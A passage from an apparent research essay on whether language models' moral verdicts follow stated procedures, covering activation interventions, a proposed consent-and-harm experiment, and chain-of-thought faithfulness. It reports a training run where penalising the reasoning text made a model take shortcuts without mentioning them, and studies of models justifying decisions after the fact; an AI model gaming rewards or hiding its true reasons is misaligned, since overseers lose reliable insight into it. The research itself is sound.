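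This is causal evidence that the bias depends on what fine-tuning changed in the layers up to that point. But the swap replaces everything the model has computed about the scenario by then, including who acted, what they knew and what happened, so we can identify the depth at which the bias arises but not the step that produces it. A difference of zero also doesn't show that the repaired model judges well, because a model that rated every side effect 5 would have the same difference.

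None of these researchers looked inside the strongest commercial models, whose weights aren't public. *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (2026) includes GPT-5, but outsiders can study that model only through its outputs.

### From a located part to a demonstrated procedure

Most findings so far show that some component of a model matters to its moral judgments, but not how the model reaches them. To demonstrate that a model implements a procedure, researchers have to state the procedure's steps first and then meet the causal account's standard for each intermediate result.

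Researchers have tested causal models of abilities other than moral judgment. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) proposes a causal model of how a language model keeps track of what the characters in a story believe, and tests it with interchange interventions on the language model's activations. Such a hypothesis can fail in many specific ways, whereas a claim that some attention heads affect moral verdicts can fail in only one.

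As of early December 2026, four searches of arXiv had found no study that tests a stated multi-step moral procedure by intervening on its intermediate variables. The searches covered causal abstraction and interchange interventions in moral judgment, alignment search for harm and consent, patching of intermediate steps, and the contrast between intentions and outcomes. They were limited to arXiv, so such a study may exist elsewhere.

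*Building Interpretable Models for Moral Decision-Making* (2026) describes a small transformer trained to choose between groups of people, and reports the causal effect of including a pregnant woman or a criminal in a group. These interventions change the model's input but don't directly alter the steps between the input and the choice.

The closest study is *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning*, by Yu, Kong and colleagues (2026). Psychologists have long held that people assign blame by first judging whether the agent acted intentionally and freely, foresaw the outcome, could have prevented it, and had a duty to do so. The researchers built a benchmark of 7,639 questions about responsibility and blame. In one story, a general lets a platoon leader choose which of two abandoned buildings to shell. The general doesn't know that workers are cleaning inside one of them, but the platoon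 leader does and chooses that building anyway.

They trained a probe for each of the five judgments and removed the part of each probe's direction that it shared with the others. They then pushed the models' activations along each direction to see whether blame rose or fell as the theory predicts, and compared the results with those from random directions and from probes trained on shuffled labels. They report that probes can read some of the five from the activations, and that those ones affect the models' judgments of blame in the predicted way.

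These are the right kind of intermediate results, and the experiment changes them directly, but it doesn't test how they combine. Suppose one model blames people only for harms that they both foresaw and could have prevented, while another gives one point of blame for foresight and one for control. If we strengthen foresight, blame generally rises in both models. But when the agent couldn't have prevented the harm, blame should stay at zero in the first model and rise in the second. Yu, Kong and colleagues also changed the activations only where the model was about to answer, and by then it may already have combined the five judgments.

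### A direct test of the running example

A direct test would start with stories in which harm and consent vary independently for two people. *Procedural Dilemma Generation for Evaluating Moral Reasoning in Humans and Language Models* (2024) is a precedent. It uses templates that vary one moral factor at a time, such as whether a harm is a means or a side effect. Its harms are all mild, because severe harm can overshadow the other factors. Severity would matter in this test too, since most people think consent excuses causing someone a sleepless night but not killing them.

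Suppose a band rehearses late in a building where Ana and Ben live. Ana lies awake until two, because of either the music or a novel she can't put down. Either she told the band beforehand that she wouldn't mind the noise, or the band never asked her. Ben's situation varies in the same way, so there are sixteen versions. Every version can mention someone lying awake, so the model can't detect harm from that phrase alone. Many people would object to ignoring a refusal even when no harm results, but the person-by-person procedure would not, so "never asked" is better than "refused".

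Sixty such settings, from barbecue smoke to borrowed tools, would give 960 stories. Human raters should confirm who is harmed, who consented and whether the act was all right. The researchers would use 40 settings to search for W1 and W2 and keep the other 20 for the test. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, includes a track on locating the variables of a stated causal model, so the researchers could choose a search method that already works on other tasks.

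The shared heads suggest a rival that earlier sections didn't consider. A model might compute a single result, "somebody has been wronged", without recording who. The table shows what each kind of network would do after three swaps at the location where the researchers think W1 is:

| What the location holds | Swap 1 | Swap 2 | Swap 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| W1 | forbid | permit | permit |
| Separate copies of H1 and C1 | forbid | permit | forbid |
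| H1 alone | permit | permit | permit |
| "Somebody has been wronged" | forbid | forbid | permit |
| Nothing that affects the verdict | permit | permit | permit |

- **Swap 1.** In the base story, the music keeps Ana awake but she had agreed to it, and Ben is unaffected. In the source, the band never asked her.
- **Swap 2.** In the base, the music disturbs nobody and the band asked nobody. In the source, it keeps Ben awake.
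- **Swap 3.** The base is the same as in the first swap. In the source, the music disturbs nobody and the band asked nobody. The researchers swap only the part of the location that best predicts Ana's consent.

Only W1 gives "forbid, permit, permit". The second swap is essential. On the 48 pairs that separate the person-by-person procedure from the harm-first procedure, a network with a single "somebody has been wronged" result would give the predicted verdict in 42, or 87.5%, which could easily be mistaken for success. Across all 256 pairs it would fail on 72, including the 6 it fails on here. In those 72 pairs, Ana isn't wronged in the source and Ben is wronged in exactly one of the two stories. A location with no effect would score 87.5% on the 72 pairs but only 25% on the 48, so the researchers need high scores on both sets.

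They would also need the controls from the earlier sections: a copy of the model with random weights, an irrelevant variable such as the day of the week, and swaps between settings, so that a value from the band story has to work in a story about smoke. Liga and colleagues' results suggest two more controls. The first is a version in which the band members lose only their own sleep, to test whether the location responds to any misfortune. The second is to collect each verdict both as a word and as a choice between two options, because the shared heads' role depended on the form of the answer.

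Barez and colleagues mention recent calls for falsifiable interpretability claims, so the researchers should decide in advance what would count as failure. They might require at least 90% on both sets of pairs, for both Ana and Ben, in the 20 settings that the search never used. The hypothesis would fail if a rival procedure, the irrelevant variable or the untrained copy did about as well, or if the third swap often changed the verdict. It would also fail if W1 passed but W2 didn't.

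Low scores everywhere would be harder to interpret, because the model might store W1 in a form that the search can't find. The researchers could check this by running the same search on a small transformer built to follow the person-by-person procedure, and by searching the language model for something it must have worked out to answer correctly, such as whether the music kept Ana awake. If both checks succeeded but the search found no W1 at any layer of the language model, and the model still gave the right verdicts in all sixteen versions, that would be good evidence that the model reaches its verdicts some other way.

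## When the reasoning is written out

The tests in earlier sections look for W1 in a network's activations. But many current models write out intermediate reasoning (a *chain of thought*) before they answer, so W1 could be in a sentence instead. If a patient has refused a painful operation that doesn't affect person 2, a model might write:

1. The operation harms person 1.
2. Person 1 did not consent.
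3. So the operation wrongs person 1.
4. The operation does not wrong person 2.
5. The hospital should not operate.

These are the steps of the person-by-person procedure. We still need to know whether the model reached its verdict by taking them.

### The network and its text

Each pass through a language model adds one token to the text. A program then runs the network again on the longer text and repeats this until the answer is complete. Only the text changes between passes.

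The procedure could therefore be in a single pass or spread over the loop. If the pass that settles line 5 only checks whether line 3 or line 4 records a wrong, then the loop of network and text implements the person-by-person procedure, but that pass alone doesn't. Similarly, when someone who can't multiply 47 by 68 in their head does it on paper, the person and the paper together carry out long multiplication. The two-unit network shows that one pass can be enough for two people. But a pass has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps it can take in sequence, so a dispute among thirty tenants might require the loop.

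*Project Ariadne* (2026) describes the loop with a formula, which we can write as

a = f(q, s₁, …, sₙ; θ),

where a is the answer, q is the question, s₁ to sₙ are the written steps and θ is the weights. In our example, q is the patient's file and s₂ is "Person 1 did not consent". The formula includes q as well as the steps because the model can still read the file when it answers. It could get everything it needs from the file and ignore what it has written.

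The mapping account can't distinguish a model that used its written steps to reach "forbid" from one that reached "forbid" first and then wrote lines 1 to 4 to fit, because both produce the same text. In either case, we can pair line 2 with C1 = 0, line 3 with W1 = 1 and line 5 with "forbid", and the transitions match. This pairing is much less arbitrary than Putnam's because the lines are in English, but it is the same for both models. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) separates two definitions of faithful reasoning for this reason. One requires only that the written steps be the correct ones, while the stricter one requires the answer to change when someone changes a step.

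The stricter definition applies the causal account to text. On the mechanistic account, we also have to ask what function the written lines have. Suppose training rewarded only correct answers, and writing down who consented made the answers more accurate. Then, on a selected-effects theory, the function of those lines is to carry that information. If raters also rewarded reasoning that sounded thoughtful, some lines may be there only because they impressed the raters.

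### Editing a line

Anyone who can make a model continue from a given text can intervene on its written reasoning. We change line 2 to "Person 1 consented", delete everything after it and let the model go on. If the verdict depends on the written steps, the model should now conclude that the operation wrongs nobody and permit it. The table shows what we should expect for each combination of file and line:

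| Patient's file | Line 2 | Verdict if it depends on the line | Verdict if it depends on the file |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| refused | did not consent | forbid | forbid |
| refused | consented | permit | forbid |
| consented | did not consent | forbid | permit |
| consented | consented | permit | permit |

Without an edit, the file and the line normally agree, so we only see the first and last rows.

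A different edit distinguishes our two procedures. We change line 2 but leave in place line 3, the statement that the operation wrongs person 1. The person-by-person procedure reads its verdict from W1, so it should still forbid the operation, while the harm-first procedure reads harm and consent directly and so should permit it.

As with swaps of activations, we learn little from many edits. Reversing the line about person 1's consent should change the verdict only if the act harms person 1 and doesn't wrong person 2, which is true in 2 × 3 = 6 of the sixteen cases. A model whose verdict didn't depend on its written reasoning would still give the predicted verdict in the other ten cases (62.5%).

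In *Breaking the Chain*, Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment on tasks that don't involve morality. Twelve models filled in a checklist or other record before answering, and a fixed rule determined which answer each record implied. The researchers then edited the record and asked for the answer again. In a fact-checking task, Qwen3-32B's verdict matched its record in 85% of cases before the edit, but it matched the record both before and after the edit in only 50%. The average drop was about 18 to 23 percentage points on three of the four tasks.

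The models relied on the record more when they needed it. In a chemistry task where the grade was the total of the checklist items, Llama-3.1-70B fell only from 70% to 64%. When the task was to trace a computer program, the largest model fell from 74% to 16%, probably because it could work out the result from the program. Our operation is probably more like the tracing task, since a capable model can infer from the file that the patient refused.

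Somov and colleagues found that the problem largely disappeared when a separate tool computed the answer from the record. A hospital could do the same by having the model fill in H1, C1, H2 and C2 and using a few lines of code to apply the rule. The verdict would then certainly depend on the checklist. But the model and the code together would implement the procedure, and the model might still fill in the checklist to suit a verdict it had already reached.

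### When models ignore an edited step

A model can also notice the edit and write that the file records a refusal. A hospital should want this, though it means that line 2 is not the only way the file can affect the verdict. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, distinguish this response from two others, silently ignoring the edit and following it to a wrong answer. They took reasoning that had led to correct answers, corrupted one step, cut off the rest and made the model continue. Gemma-2-9B followed the error 3.9% of the time on school mathematics, 22.3% on a test of general knowledge and 40.9% on harder reasoning tasks. The type of edit explained little of this variation. Even with edits to numbers alone, the rate rose from 3.9% on school mathematics to 64.5% on harder arithmetic.

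Jia and Mu conclude that the model ignores its own reasoning on easy tasks. This is slightly too strong, because the model might use its written step unless something is wrong with it, and only then fall back on the question.

Editing the text may also exaggerate how much a step matters, because it leaves the model with inconsistent text. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, compared edits with interchange interventions on the activations at the written step. Their models followed chains of two to six made-up facts and wrote down each intermediate result. In Qwen3-4B, editing the text produced the predicted new answer 88.2% of the time, compared with 76.9% for swapping the activations and about 11% for swaps at random positions.

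They recommend treating scores from text editing as upper limits. But swapping the activations of the original fact in the prompt worked only 83% of the time, so some of the gap may arise because a swap at one layer doesn't transfer everything. The smaller Qwen3-1.7B relied on its written steps much less as the chains grew longer. The success rate of swaps fell from 68.4% for two steps to 29.7% for six, so harder questions don't always make the written steps matter more.

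### Reasons that don't explain the verdict

Written reasoning can leave out what decided the case. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues showed models worked examples in which the correct option was always (A). The models then tended to choose (A) on new questions too, and justified the choice on other grounds. The problem persists in newer models. Jia and Mu cite a 2025 finding by Chen and colleagues that when models trained to reason rely on a hint, they mention it less than 20% of the time. The hospital model with an exception for patients who need an interpreter could similarly write a plausible paragraph about risks and benefits without mentioning interpreters.

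A model may also compose its reasons to fit a decision it has already made. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) studied models deciding whether to use an external tool. A linear probe could predict the decision, in some cases before the model wrote any reasoning. When the researchers pushed the activations towards the opposite decision, the model's behaviour changed in 7 to 79% of examples, depending on the model and the test. The written reasoning often justified the new decision.

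How often this happens seems to depend on difficulty. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) tracked DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS as they reasoned. On questions that mostly required recall, probes could identify the final answer near the start, long before a reader of the text could. On graduate-level science questions, the probes did little better than chance at first, and in DeepSeek-R1 they improved at almost the same rate as the reader. The models changed course in the text almost only in responses where the probes also showed a large change, so some of the hesitation was genuine.

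Nobody knows whether a typical moral case is more like a question a model can answer directly or one it needs written steps to answer. A model may recognise a cruel act as easily as it recalls a capital city, and may need written steps only for cases that involve many people or conflicting duties.

### What writing does to moral choices

In moral cases, the style of the reasoning can be especially misleading. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (Kasat, Singh and colleagues, 2026) classified more than 600 answers from 13 models by Lawrence Kohlberg's stages of moral development, which run from avoiding punishment to applying universal principles. The top two stages accounted for 86% of the answers, compared with about 20% for human adults, and the models' reasoning hardly varied between dilemmas. Some models gave high-stage reasons for choices that the researchers considered low-stage. This result is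 hard to interpret because Kohlberg graded people's reasons and allowed that two people at the same stage could choose differently.

Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, gave five models 100 moral scenarios with their reasoning mode on and off. Switching modes changed the ethical theory the models named more often than it changed their verdicts. We would expect this if the models added the theory afterwards as a label. But it could also happen if they applied the theories, since different theories often give the same verdict, as all four candidate procedures did about the false promise.

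Writing about a moral question affects what models choose. *Principled Under Pressure* (2026) tested two models that sometimes acted against their own moral judgment. Compared with a non-moral writing task of the same length, writing about what was at stake reduced such choices by about 28% in OLMo-3 and 70% in Llama-3.1, so the subject of the text matters, not just the extra computation. But OLMo-3 rarely finished its reasoning within the word limit, and naming the relevant norm was enough to produce about a third of the effect. Some of the benefit may therefore come from a reminder of the norm rather than from step-by-step reasoning.

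*Think Before You Lie* (2026) likewise found that models chose honesty more often when they had to reason first. It argues that reasoning plays a fundamentally different role in such choices than in mathematics. But reasoning does not make verdicts reliable. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026), the verdicts of four reasoning models still changed substantially with superficial features of the question, such as where the instructions appeared.

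### Penalising the text

Training can make a model's written reasoning worse evidence of what the model is doing. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally let a penalty for taking shortcuts apply to the model's written reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

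Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes further details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and not part of any production model. Signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26% while mentions of shortcuts in its reasoning fell, so someone who read only the reasoning would have thought the problem was shrinking. In a comparable run without the penalty on the text, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop in mentions.

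We can't tell from one small run how common the effect is, but it shows how pressure on the written reasoning can make it no longer match what the model does. If raters marked down any reasoning that treated an interpreter as relevant, the hospital's model might stop mentioning interpreters but still apply the exception.

### Changing theories between steps

*Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, which first appeared in March 2026, examines how moral reasoning develops from one written step to the next. GPT-5, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B each judged 400 scenarios from each of three benchmarks: Moral Stories, ETHICS and Social Chemistry 101. For each scenario, they identified the issue, considered intentions and context, looked at it from several perspectives and reached a judgment, writing out each of these four steps. Another model divided 100 points among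 five ethical theories for each step.

The leading theory changed from one step to the next 55.4% to 57.7% of the time, depending on the model, and only about one response in six kept the same theory throughout. All three models moved towards utilitarianism, which judges acts by their effects on everyone's welfare, at the third step. The instruction to consider several perspectives may have encouraged this.

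These shifts are smaller than they sound. The leading theory averaged only about 24 to 29 points at each step, compared with 20 for each theory under an even split, so a slight change of emphasis could count as a switch. Human annotators rated steady and shifting responses as equally coherent. Shifting may even improve accuracy. In a separate experiment with six OpenAI models, accuracy was 60.8% when the models wrote structured steps and could use any theory, but 53.4% when they had to keep to one.

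For the two open models, the researchers trained linear probes to predict, from the activations at the end of each step, how the points were divided. The probes' error was 16.8 to 22.2% lower than that of a baseline using only the step number. They worked best at layer 63 of 81 in Llama and layer 17 in Qwen, although many other layers worked nearly as well. A probe at the end of a step could just be detecting what the model has just written, because the activations after a paragraph about duties probably reflect that topic.

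The researchers also tried to make the reasoning steadier by changing the models' activations. This increased the accuracy advantage of steady responses in Qwen but eliminated it in Llama, and the comparison was between compressed and uncompressed models. So we don't know whether either model's verdicts depend on the theories it mentions.

### People who reason afterwards

The psychologist Jonathan Haidt argued in 2001 that human moral reasoning often has the same fault. He thought moral judgments usually come from quick intuitions, and that people make up most of their reasons afterwards. His best-known example is a story about a brother and sister who secretly have sex once, use contraception and come to no harm. Many people say this is wrong because it risks birth defects or emotional damage, and still say it is wrong after an interviewer reminds them that the story rules these out.

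*A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) explains that Haidt thinks we absorb the justifications we hear, so a justification that didn't cause one judgment may help cause a similar one later. This could also happen within a single conversation with a language model, because a justification written too late to affect the first answer is still in the text when the user asks the next question.

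Critics have challenged both the example and the conclusion. David Pizarro and Paul Bloom replied in 2003 that earlier reasoning can shape our intuitions, as when someone who has thought hard about animal suffering comes to find meat disgusting. In 2015, Edward Royzman and colleagues found that many people didn't believe that the act was harmless to the siblings. If so, these people had a reason for their verdict. Joseph Paxton, Leo Ungar and Joshua Greene (2012) gave people either a strong or a weak argument for tolerating the siblings' act. When people had time to reflect, the strong argument made them more accepting than the weak one did. This reply is the most useful here because the researchers changed the reasons and observed the effect on the verdict. It shows that reasoning can cause moral judgments, though not how often it does.

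If people often judge first and reason later, it may seem unfair to make faithful written reasoning a condition of moral judgment for models. This is a good objection. The experienced nurse from an earlier section can judge correctly that a colleague is mistreating a patient without being able to report any steps. A network could likewise compute W1 in its activations and then write a poor explanation.

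The objection is much weaker when people want to use the text as evidence. Suppose a regulator approves the hospital's model because its written reasons never mention a patient's language. If those reasons don't affect its verdicts, the fact that human doctors also rationalise doesn't help the patients. We also have other evidence about a doctor, such as past conduct and what colleagues have seen. And a model's hidden bias, unlike a doctor's, is repeated in every hospital that installs it. The standard for written reasoning should therefore depend on how much people intend to rely on it, even if few humans would meet that standard.

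### Testing the written steps

The sixty settings proposed for the direct test of the running example would also work for testing written reasoning. The model would write a line for each person's harm, each person's consent, W1 and W2 before giving its verdict. Researchers would then edit one line at a time, sometimes introducing an error and sometimes correcting one, because Somov and colleagues found that models follow edits that introduce errors more readily than edits that correct them. The researchers should report separately on the cases in which the verdict ought to change. The verdict should stay the same when they reword a line without changing its meaning or edit an irrelevant line, such as one about the day of the week.

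They should also change the story while keeping the written lines fixed. If they rewrite the story so that the band never asked Ana about the noise, but the lines still record her consent, a verdict that depends only on the lines will stay the same.

A careful model might notice the conflict, write that the earlier line was mistaken, correct W1 and follow the correction. It shouldn't fail the test for that, because the written steps still carry the procedure. Only a silent departure from those steps counts against it. Researchers would need to define a silent departure before they start and have people check the classifications. In Jia and Mu's study, an automated judge classed between 4.0% and 89.2% of responses as silently ignoring the edit, depending on its instructions.

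Editing the written steps can't reveal a factor that the model never writes down. To find one, researchers could vary details such as whether a patient needs an interpreter, and look for verdicts that change while the written steps stay the same. They could also train a probe to predict the verdict from the model's activations before it writes the first step, then push the activations towards the opposite verdict. If "Person 1 did not consent" turns into "Person 1 consented" while the story still records a refusal, the model is fitting its reasons to its verdict. If the steps remain accurate and the final verdict still follows from them, the loop of network and text is a good candidate for what implements the procedure.
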